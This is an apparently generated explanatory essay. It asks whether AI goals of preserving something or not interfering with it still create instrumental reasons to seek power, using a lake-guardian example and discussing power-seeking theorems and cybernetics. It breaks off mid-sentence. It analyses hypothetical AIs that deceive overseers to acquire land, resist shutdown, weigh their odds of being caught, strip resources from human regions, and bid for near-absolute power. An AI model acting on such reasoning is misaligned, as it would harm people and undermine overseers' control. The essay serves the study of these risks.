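# Whether goals of preservation and non-interference still give an AI reasons to acquire power

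## What does it mean to tell an AI to preserve something or leave it alone?

Many AI safety researchers argue that a capable AI would have reason to seek power, including money, computing power, information and influence, because these help with almost any goal. The usual examples are AIs that try to make as many paperclips or win as many chess games as possible. Whether an AI with a goal of preservation would also need more power depends a good deal on what exactly people have asked it to do. An AI told to keep a forest or a computer network as it is, or to see that nobody disturbs it, may need little beyond what it already has, because it doesn't have to produce anything.

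Suppose that a water authority puts an AI in charge of a lake. The AI reads the gauges, works the gate at the outlet, and has a budget for repairs and legal advice. Farmers upstream draw water from the river that feeds the lake. Two towns further up the valley plan a dam on the same river, which would lower the lake by about two metres. The authority tells the AI to protect the lake, and could mean at least four things by it:

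- Keep the lake as it is today.
- Keep the lake as it would have been without the AI.
- See that nobody interferes with the lake.
- Do not interfere with the lake yourself.

Now take a single act. The AI could stop the dam by buying the land on which the towns mean to build it.

A *preservation goal* scores outcomes by how well a chosen part of the world (the *domain*) stays in a given state or on a given course. An AI that must keep the lake as it is today has such a goal. The dam would lower the lake, so the AI has reason to buy the land, but only while the dam threatens the water level. If the towns redesigned the dam to store spring floods and release them in August, which kept the lake steadier than before, the AI would have reason to help build it.

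Keeping the lake as it would have been without the AI is also a preservation goal, but it has a different *baseline*, the state or course of events against which one measures change. Without the AI, the towns would have built their dam, so the baseline is a lowered lake. If the lake stays full because the AI bought the land, it departs from that baseline, and the purchase counts as a failure under this goal.

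An AI with a *non-interference goal* aims to minimize interference with the domain, whoever causes it. It has reason to buy the land even if the dam wouldn't change the water level, because the towns would still be altering the river that feeds the lake. It also has reason to stop the farmers' pumps, even though the lake's current level depends on them.

"Do not interfere yourself" is a *non-interference constraint*. It limits the AI's own actions and does not require it to stop others, so the AI has no duty to prevent the dam. Whether buying the land would break the rule is debatable, but the rule gives the AI no reason to buy it.

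Other disturbances (changes to the domain that the AI did not cause) divide the instructions differently.

| Instruction | A dry summer lowers the lake | The farmers stop drawing water and the lake rises |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as it is today | Refill it | Let the extra water out, or get the farmers pumping again |
| Keep it as it would have been without the AI | Leave it low; the drought would have come anyway | Leave it high |
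| See that nobody interferes | Leave it low; nobody has interfered, and refilling it would be interference | Nothing to undo; the AI already had reason to make the farmers stop |
| Do not interfere yourself | Leave it low | Leave it high |

The constraint and the without-the-AI baseline differ once the AI has already affected events, though they may look equivalent in the table. Suppose the towns read the AI's published water forecasts and cancel the dam as a result. An AI whose goal is to match what would have happened without it now has a reason to get the dam project restarted, while an AI under the constraint does not.

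Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) encountered the difference between the two baselines in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, when they considered how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over vases. A naive remedy is to penalise the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. They pointed out that such a robot would not only avoid causing changes but also resist changes from every other source, including natural processes and other agents. Their better suggestion was to compare the future under the robot's actual conduct with the future in which it behaves very passively. This leaves out changes that would have happened anyway, but passivity is harder to define than it sounds. For example, a robot that freezes while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

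They also warned that whether a state counts as preserved may depend entirely on how one describes it. A spinning fan is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another. The same is true of a lake, since fresh water runs through it every day. An AI that measures only the lake's water level could keep it constant while the fish die.

### Goals, policies and expected utility

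Arguments about what an AI has reason to do usually borrow their vocabulary from decision theory. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. For the lake it could be as crude as 1 if the water stands within ten centimetres of today's level ten years from now, and 0 if it does not. A *policy* (some authors write "strategy") lays down what the agent does in every situation that it might meet. Since the world is uncertain, a policy does not fix one outcome. It fixes a probability for each, and the *expected utility* of a policy π is the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities:

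EU(π) = Σ P(outcome | π) × u(outcome)

An *expected-utility maximiser* follows a policy for which this sum is as large as possible.

In the lake example, suppose the AI estimates a 40% chance that the dam will be built if it only works the gate, and a 5% chance if it also buys the land. It expects to hold the lake's level with probability 0.9 if there is no dam and 0.2 if there is one. The expected utility of only working the gate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Buying the land as well raises it to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865, so an AI that maximises this utility function buys the land.

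Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, argued that agents whose preferences do not fit any utility function can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. On this argument, a system that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove the weakness. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption about how agents pursue their goals, but doubts the arguments that any well-optimised agent must be an expected-utility maximiser. Describing an AI by a utility function also suits some of the four instructions better than others, because a utility function over outcomes expresses "keep the lake as it is" much more naturally than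 "do not touch it".

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. The AI at the lake doesn't value owning land in itself, but it has an *instrumental reason* to buy this plot because the purchase makes a steady lake more likely.

### Instrumental convergence

Very different final goals can give rise to the same instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean only a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. For example, a chess-playing robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so being switched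 off is a very bad result by the measure of its own goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) found the word "drive" misleading, since nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, even though it is useful to do so. Bostrom restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that several things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

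Bostrom also discussed a case much like the lake. He argued that a superintelligent AI that cared only about what happens inside one small region of space, such as its home planet, would still have instrumental reasons to gather resources from far outside that region. It could use them partly to work out better ways of using what is inside, and partly to build "ever-more robust defenses" around the region.

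The argument does depend on expansion taking little effort. Bostrom was imagining space probes that copy themselves, so one successful launch would be enough to start all later expansion. He granted that an agent without such technology, or one competing with others of similar strength, may often find that further resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them. This applies to an AI with a municipal budget.

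An AI that cares about a region may still change it heavily. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which an agent strips the regions it is indifferent to whenever doing so yields a net gain, and heavily reworks the regions it has preferences about. However, the agent in the paper's main example aims to change as much as it can to suit its preferences, which is different from wanting a region to stay as it is.

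### What counts as acquiring power

Power, in this literature, is roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney explains on this basis why survival, information and resources all belong under the heading. An agent that no longer exists has only one future open to it. One that learns something for free can still do everything it could have done in ignorance, and can now also fit its acts to the facts. Money, energy and computing power help with nearly any project. Formal definitions differ over what makes one range of outcomes wider than another, but the informal idea is enough to sort out what an AI might do at a lake:

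- It can take resources: water rights, land, a larger budget, more computing power.
- It can watch, with sensors along the river or by reading the towns' correspondence.
- It can restrain others, by locking the farmers' pumps or tying up the dam in court.
- It can make its own position hard to reverse, by keeping backup copies of itself or by becoming the only party able to work the gates.

An AI can cause harm without trying to gain or keep power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies electricity to only one of them during certain storms. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it. Gaining power isn't always a fault, either. A water authority may well want its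 AI to have more sensors. Carlsmith accepts that systems with good objectives will also have uses for power, but their objectives can specify which ways of getting it are acceptable.

A guardian has particular reason to control things that others could use to change what it protects. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders, who were rewarded only for staying out of sight, learned to lock away the arena's ramps. They had no obvious use for the ramps themselves, but the seekers could use them to get over the hiders' defences. Carlsmith concludes that agents in competitive settings have reason to control whatever would be useful to their opponents. Similarly, the lake's guardian has reason to control the plot of land in the valley only because somebody else could build a dam on it. Many more things might help other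 people change a lake than are needed to look after it.

### Having a reason and having enough reason

The argument so far shows only that some protective goals give an AI *a* reason to acquire power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the literature often treats this as if it established much stronger claims. One is that the agent will pursue power. This doesn't follow from the fact that power would help with a goal, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. A still stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law.

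In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes having left this point too vague and sets out what an agent would have to weigh. The agent compares its best option that involves seizing power with its best option that does not. Its choice depends on how satisfactory the second option is, how much it values what the power would bring, how much it dislikes the steps needed to seize it, how likely it is to fail, and how bad failure would be. This assumes that the agent cares about outcomes over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code has little reason to seize power, but one told to keep a lake as it is, with no end date, has plenty of time to do both.

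These considerations can outweigh an AI's reason to acquire power without removing it, as we can see by adding them to the invented figures from before. Buying the land was worth 0.865 and working the gate 0.62, so the AI had a reason of size 0.245 to buy. Suppose it could only get the land by deceiving the water authority, and its utility function takes off 0.3 for deceit. Buying is then worth 0.565, which is less than working the gate, so the AI doesn't buy. Or suppose the AI has no scruples, but the authority would uncover the scheme half the time and switch the AI off, leaving the lake a 0.3 chance of holding its level. Buying is then worth 0.5 × 0.865 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.58, so the AI still does better by working the gate.

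Thorstad's bank example is like the first of these cases, because other values provide the restraint. It is less reassuring about an AI whose utility function contains only the lake, though Thorstad can fairly reply that someone still has to show that developers will build and deploy anything so single-minded. The second kind of restraint depends on the AI being weak enough to get caught. If its chance of discovery falls from one half to one in ten, the same purchase is worth about 0.81, and the AI goes ahead. Scruples can also stop restraining an AI as its abilities grow. Carlsmith worries that an AI far stronger than everyone around it would have so many routes to power that it could probably find one its inhibitions don't cover, such as a way of getting the land without deceit. Once taking power is that easy and safe, a slight preference for having it is enough to make the AI take it.

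## Do the theorems on power-seeking apply to preservation goals?

Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence. They prove that, in a simplified world, agents with a wide range of goals would gather resources or keep their options open. These *power-seeking theorems* mostly concern agents whose goals nobody knows in advance. The AI at the lake has a known goal, which it might satisfy by doing nothing, so the theorems may not cover it.

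### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model fits the lake best, because it separates the parts of the world that an agent values from the parts that it doesn't. The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it commits there, though it can always do nothing. Resources include energy, matter, machines, techniques and the means of reaching distant regions. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool.

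The agent's utility is a sum over the regions, and only their final states count:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest. It is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value in every state the region could be in. An AI whose utility function depends only on the lake is indifferent to the farms, the towns and everything else.

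A *cheap lunch* is a course of action within one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans in other regions if it needs only resources that those plans don't use.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to region *i*, has an optimal strategy, and has a cheap lunch in region *i* that is compatible with that strategy. By Theorem 1, at least one optimal strategy then takes resources from region *i*. The proof adds the lunch to the original strategy. The agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere, and it loses nothing in region *i* because it doesn't care what happens there. But this doesn't show that taking the resources is better than leaving the region alone, since a strategy that does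 the latter may also be optimal.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the options are no longer tied. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without drawing on region *i*. If the resources from a cheap lunch in region *i* would let the agent score more than *u*, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region *i*.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about region *i*. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of region *i* can make to the agent's utility. If the extra resources would raise the score elsewhere above *u* + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes resources from region *i*.

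In the theorems, an agent "takes resources" if it performs even one productive action, such as putting solar panels on bare rock. The stronger claim, that a powerful agent would strip the regions it doesn't value, depends on how many resources the stripping would use up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the agent would usually gain more than it used. They point out that each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. They accept that an agent might trade with people instead of robbing them, but only while trade gains it more resources.

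A preservation goal fits easily into this model. The agent's utility depends only on the state of one region, the domain, so it has no reason to strip the domain for the sake of other regions. Whether it has reason to strip any other region depends on the condition in Theorem 2, which is whether more resources could leave the domain in a better final state than the agent could otherwise achieve. If the domain stays as it should without any help, *u* is already the maximum, and more resources cannot improve on it.

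### A variation on the Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 1, 0 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

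If region *h* has a weight of zero and the other regions, which the agent values, start with at least *m* 0s, every optimal strategy burns all of *h*'s bits or all but one. If *h* has a positive weight, the agent changes *h*'s 0s to 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine humanity living in *h* and conclude that this agent would not leave people alone in either case.

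However, their agent wants as many 1s as possible and has plenty of 0s to change. Nothing else ever changes the bits, so the agent never has to defend any. The following variation, which is this report's own, gives it something to preserve. It has a protected region *p* of ten bits and an outside region *h* of 100 bits, all of them 1s. The agent starts with no energy. Its utility is the number of 1s in *p* at the end, and *h* has a weight of zero.

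If nothing disturbs *p*, the score is ten whatever happens in *h*, so inaction is optimal. Burning every bit in *h* is also optimal, which is the tie from Theorem 1. Inaction would be optimal for the original agent too if the only region it valued began full of 1s. The preservation goal requires no action here because the world already gets the top score.

Now let *k* of the bits in *p* drop from 1 to 0, early enough for the agent to repair them. Each repair uses one unit of energy. The agent could get that energy from *p* by burning some damaged bits to repair others, but it would permanently lose about half of the damaged bits. If it burns *k* bits in *h* instead, it can repair all the damaged bits in *p*.

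| Bits in *p* that drop to 0 (*k*) | Best score without touching *h* | Best score using *h* | Fewest bits burned in *h* for that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Whenever *k* is above zero, Theorem 2 applies and every optimal strategy burns at least *k* bits in *h*. The agent's goal concerns only *p*, so it can use everything outside *p* as material for repairing *p*. Similarly, in a dry summer, an AI that values only a lake has reason to refill it from the reservoir that supplies a nearby town. The AI won't take the town's loss into account unless someone has made that part of its goal.

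Suppose the agent's goal also gives *w* points for each 1 that survives in *h*. When four bits in *p* drop, the agent can burn two of them to repair the other two, which gains two points. Or it can burn four bits in *h* and repair all four, which gains 4 − 4*w*. Burning bits in *h* is better as long as *w* is below one half, so the agent would still do it if it valued each bit there almost half as much as one in *p*. Theorem 3 guarantees this only for *w* below 0.02, because it compares the gain of two points with everything *h* could lose (100*w*) instead of just the four bits at stake.

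Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the designers choose the weights. They could easily give a large weight to the region where people live, and resources would then flow into it. This partly works in the variation, where an agent with *w* above one half leaves *h* alone when four bits drop but also gives up two of the bits it was supposed to protect. The designers would also have to choose a weight for everything the AI could use to maintain the lake. If they write only "keep the lake at today's level", they give all of it a weight of zero, probably without meaning to.

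Thorstad also suggests ways of making an agent less willing to sacrifice one region to another. Designers could cap its utility, or multiply the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge it not catastrophic. A cap doesn't help here, because the agent in the variation burns *h* even though it can never score more than ten. Multiplying by that probability might well rule out a disaster, but it would hardly affect smaller acts such as buying up a valley, which few people would call catastrophic.

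The variation also supports Thorstad in one respect. If the agent knows that four bits will drop, it has no use for a fifth unit of energy, whereas the original agent keeps burning bits until it runs out of 0s to change or bits to burn. This restraint depends on the agent knowing *k*. If it must gather its energy beforehand without knowing *k*, even a unit that it would need only in a one-in-a-million case adds about a millionth of a point to its expected score, and the agent will burn a bit in *h* to get that unit because the bit is worth nothing to it.

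The model also counts only the final state, so the agent could leave its damaged bits alone for most of the time and repair them shortly before the end, which would never take much more than ten units. But "keep the lake as it is" presumably means at every moment. If every step counted and one bit dropped every ten steps, prompt repairs would use up all 100 bits of *h* in 1,000 steps.

### What holds for most reward functions

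The agent in the Bit Universe stands outside its world, so nobody can switch it off. Shutdown is central to a later set of theorems by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to a next state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function *R* gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards.

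Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging over many reward functions, drawn from some distribution D:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. For example, suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that lets the agent settle in the better of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

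This measure depends on D, and a distribution that rewards only the dead end would give the dead end the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim about "most" reward functions. Shuffling which states get which rewards produces different versions of a reward function, and all these versions together form its *orbit*. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions support it as oppose it.

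Suppose the AI at the lake can end up in one of three lasting states: switched off, running beside a full lake, or running beside a low one. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Being switched off is best in two of them, and continuing to run is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. If an agent maximises its average reward over the long run and can reach several lasting states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any particular one of them, including shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own scoring.

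Keeping options open sometimes also means preserving things. Turner and colleagues expect that optimal policies in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, since an agent with an intact vase can still break it later.

The theorems don't make power-seeking optimal by definition. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with more POWER than going north-east does (3/4 versus 2/3). But when rewards are random, going north has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals.

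These results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies using the idea of *retargetability*. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its goal redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. When one option leads to more outcomes than another, more of the possible goals will lead a retargetable system to choose it, even if the system is far from optimal.

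### Why a chosen goal is different

None of this settles what an AI with one particular goal would do. In the example with three lasting conditions, if the lake stays full on its own when the AI is off, a preservation goal gives a reward of 1 to being switched off, 1 to running beside a full lake and 0 to running beside a low one. The AI then has no reason to resist being switched off. If the towns would instead drain the lake as soon as the AI was off, the rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the AI has a reason to keep running. Four of the six orders favour running in both cases, so that count doesn't show whether this AI has a reason to resist. That depends on what would happen to the lake without the AI.

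Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad goes further and argues that facts about shuffled goals are "motivationally inert". Suppose that someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would favour robbery, but we can't infer from this what the person will do, or even that they could easily have turned out a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous.

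Thorstad's second argument replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. An agent that enters can move around inside but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. Either adding Dreamland would be a very easy way to make AIs harmless, or a sensible agent would notice that its states are all much the same. If the agent would notice this, the number of states shouldn't have mattered for shutdown either.

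For preservation goals, I would expect the states in Dreamland to count as the same.

The reward depends only on the lake, so a thousand ways of counting sheep are worth the same if the lake is full in all of them. The AI's choice would depend on whether the lake is safe once the AI has gone in.

Thorstad's two arguments remove one reason to think the AI at the lake would seek power, which is that most goals favour seeking it. They don't show that this AI wouldn't seek power. Neither argument affects the variation on the Bit Universe, because it works out what one known goal requires and doesn't depend on counting goals.

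### Which positions give more power

Tarsney avoids several of the earlier theorems' assumptions by treating power as the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about from a given position. Tarsney considers a "random agent", an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are almost entirely unknown. Its utility function comes from a process that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces one that values all outcomes equally.

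If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For example, if the AI spends its budget on land, it can't spend the same money on repairing the gate.

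Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. The proof compares two kinds of influence, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise any single outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

An agent that accepts nine of the ten outcomes does better by ruling out the bad one, which raises its expected utility from 11/12 to 1. An agent that accepts only one outcome does better by making that one more likely, which raises its expected utility from 1/9 to 1/4. A preservation goal can put an AI in either position. If the AI has to keep the lake within a metre of today's level, most futures may be acceptable, and it mainly needs to be able to block a few bad ones, such as the dam. If it has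 to keep every reed bed and sandbank where it is, almost no futures are acceptable, and it needs to be able to control events in detail.

The ranking is clearest for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position to it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and may predict little where many strong parties keep each other in check. Even an AI with such a chance may decline it if its prospects are already very good or if seeking power has large downsides.

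An AI with a preservation goal may well have a very good chance of achieving it already. Suppose the lake has a 99% chance of keeping its level if the AI does nothing special, and a failed bid for absolute power would mean losing the lake. The bid is worth making only if its chance of failure is below 1%. When the dam was on the way and the AI could only work the gate, the lake's chance was 62%, so the AI would accept up to a 38% risk of failure. The lake's chance also falls as the period gets longer. If it is 99% safe in any one year and the years are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century unchanged. A goal with no end date can therefore make an AI willing to risk a bid for power even when the danger in any given year is small.

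Tarsney leaves open how far seeking power means taking it from others. It need not mean that at all. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept whatever the others proposed, all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way. So whether an AI with a preservation goal has reason to take power from others can depend on the source of the disturbance. It can prepare for a drought by storing water, which need not weaken anybody. But if two towns are determined to lower the lake, the AI can guarantee the lake's level only if the towns lack the power to change it.

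### From useful power to catastrophic power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow, like Thorstad, separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue, and stresses the drawbacks of pursuing it. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk.

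Gallow then asks which choices an agent would tend to make if its desires were random. Such an agent would tend somewhat to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

The last finding offers little comfort about the lake, for the same reason that the theorems of Turner and colleagues gave little cause for alarm. Random desires could balance out overall even if one particular desire gave an AI a strong reason to acquire resources. Gallow's point that pursuing power has drawbacks does carry over, but the drawbacks are different. Gathering resources delays the milk, whereas an AI guarding a steady lake can gather them for years without harm to the lake. Gallow also warns against assuming that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence,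 since drawbacks depend on what the agent wants, and we don't know what a superintelligence would want. But here we are supposing that the AI values only the lake, so harm to the farms and towns wouldn't deter it. The risk of failing, or of using up resources that the lake will need, could.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that an agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad adds that their results are equally compatible with an AI that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

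Saving the whales is a preservation goal, though, and an AI might be best placed to achieve it if it controlled the world's fishing fleets and shipping lanes. Whether the AI would go that far depends partly on what else it values. Thorstad thinks that capable systems are unlikely to be so single-minded, and reports asking GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that such systems don't treat a stated goal as their only value, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power.

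It also depends on how much power the goal requires. In the variation on the Bit Universe, an agent that knew four bits would drop needed four units of energy and had no use for more. Thorstad's doubts are well founded for a domain like that, since an AI could look after it with modest means and then stop acquiring power. They are less well founded where disturbances are frequent or hard to predict, or where they come from people who would have to lose power before the domain was safe. None of the theorems gives a value for *k*, which depends on the domain and on how closely the AI has to control it.

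## How much control and monitoring does it take to keep something unchanged?

Engineers and biologists treat preservation as a problem of *regulation*, keeping some quantity within acceptable limits despite outside disturbances. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and the AI at the lake regulates the water level. Some results in this field show that any regulator, whether a machine, an animal or a government, needs a minimum range of responses and a minimum amount of information.

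### Matching responses to disturbances

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described regulation as a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Here is such a table for the lake, with invented figures. Each cell gives the change in water level, in centimetres, by the end of the week.

| The week's weather | Gate shut | Gate half open | Gate fully open |
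|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Normal | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Storm | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| Flood | +30 | +20 | +10 |

The AI can keep the level unchanged in a drought, a normal week or a storm. In a flood, it can only limit the rise to 10 cm.

No cleverer use of the gate would get round this. No number appears twice in the same column, so each gate setting produces a given level in only one kind of week. Three settings can produce the same level in at most three kinds of week, and the fourth has to end differently. In general, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, and no outcome repeats within a column, the regulator must let through at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, where the variety of a set is the number of different things in it. If *V* stands for the logarithm of that number, the law becomes:

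V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

To hold the lake at exactly one level, the AI therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The law concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how bad they are. If the gate jams and can no longer open fully, the AI could still keep the number of outcomes to two (0 and +20 cm). Allowing a third outcome of +10 cm would be better, because a storm would then raise the lake by 10 cm instead of 20.

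An AI with too few responses has a reason to acquire more, such as a second outlet or a set of pumps, and each of these widens the range of outcomes it can bring about. But Ashby listed other options for a regulator too small for its task. It can accept a lower standard or discover that the disturbances are less varied than they seemed. If floods at the lake come only after a week of heavy snowmelt, the AI can lower the water by 10 cm beforehand without new equipment.

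Ashby also pointed out that perfect regulation makes complete control possible. If a regulator can produce any chosen outcome despite every disturbance, whoever sets its target decides what happens. An AI with enough pumps and gates to hold the lake at today's level in any weather could probably also hold it a metre lower. So power that an AI acquires for preservation remains available for other purposes, to the AI or to anyone who can change its instructions.

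Keeping one thing constant can make other things vary more. Ashby's example is a driver on a winding lane, who constantly turns the wheel to keep the car the same distance from the verge. Similarly, if a lake's level never changes, water must flow out as fast as it flows in. People downstream would then get the full force of every flood and drought, which an unregulated lake would have softened.

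The law has an important exception, because outcomes can repeat within a column when something absorbs the differences between disturbances. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent closely. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term *K* for this kind of buffering:

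V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

Suppose the water authority builds a long weir, a low wall over which surplus water spills, at exactly today's level. If the AI keeps the gate shut, the change is 0 in all four kinds of week. The AI needs only one response and doesn't have to know the weather. A fixed weir also gives the AI hardly any power, since nobody can use it to hold the lake at some other level.

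### What monitoring adds

The player who responds in Ashby's game sees the disturbance first. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much difference seeing can make. They measured uncertainty about a system by its *entropy*:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A valve that is equally likely to be open or shut has an entropy of 1 bit, and a valve that is certainly shut has an entropy of 0. *Open-loop control* acts without looking at the system's state, and *closed-loop control* observes it first. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

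ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the drop in entropy that a controller achieves after observing the system, ΔH(open) is the largest drop it could achieve without observing it, and I(X; C) is the information, in bits, that it gains about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

Their example can be applied to a valve. Suppose the valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and the AI can only leave it alone or turn it to its other position. If the AI can't see the valve, the valve will still be equally likely to be open or shut afterwards, whatever the AI does. If the AI looks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the valve ends up shut. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer follow-up by Touchette and Lloyd, covers the case of a faulty sensor.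 If the reading is wrong one time in ten, the AI gains only about 0.53 bits. The valve then ends up in the wrong position one time in ten, so its entropy also falls by about 0.53 bits.

A controller may need no information if it can take an action that produces the same result from different starting states. If a spring pulled the valve shut from either position, the AI would not need to check which position the valve was in. The weir works the same way, because it brings many different water levels down to one.

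This result supports the modest claim that an AI has to observe something if it can't keep its domain steady enough by acting blindly. But a limit on what is achievable doesn't give an AI a motive to monitor more, and an AI whose lake sits behind a good weir gains nothing by watching it more closely. The theorem also gives only the most that information can help, and often it will help less. An accurate flood forecast is no use to an AI that has already opened its gate fully and has no other way to respond. Low entropy also isn't the same as preservation, since a lake that is certain to be dry has an entropy of zero. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as only a prerequisite for control.

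Most domains go on changing, so a guardian needs a steady supply of information. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved how large the supply must be. A controller has to receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to grow if the control stopped. For something with two positions that flips at random at a rate γ, and which the controller wants in the right position for a fraction ρ of the time, this gives

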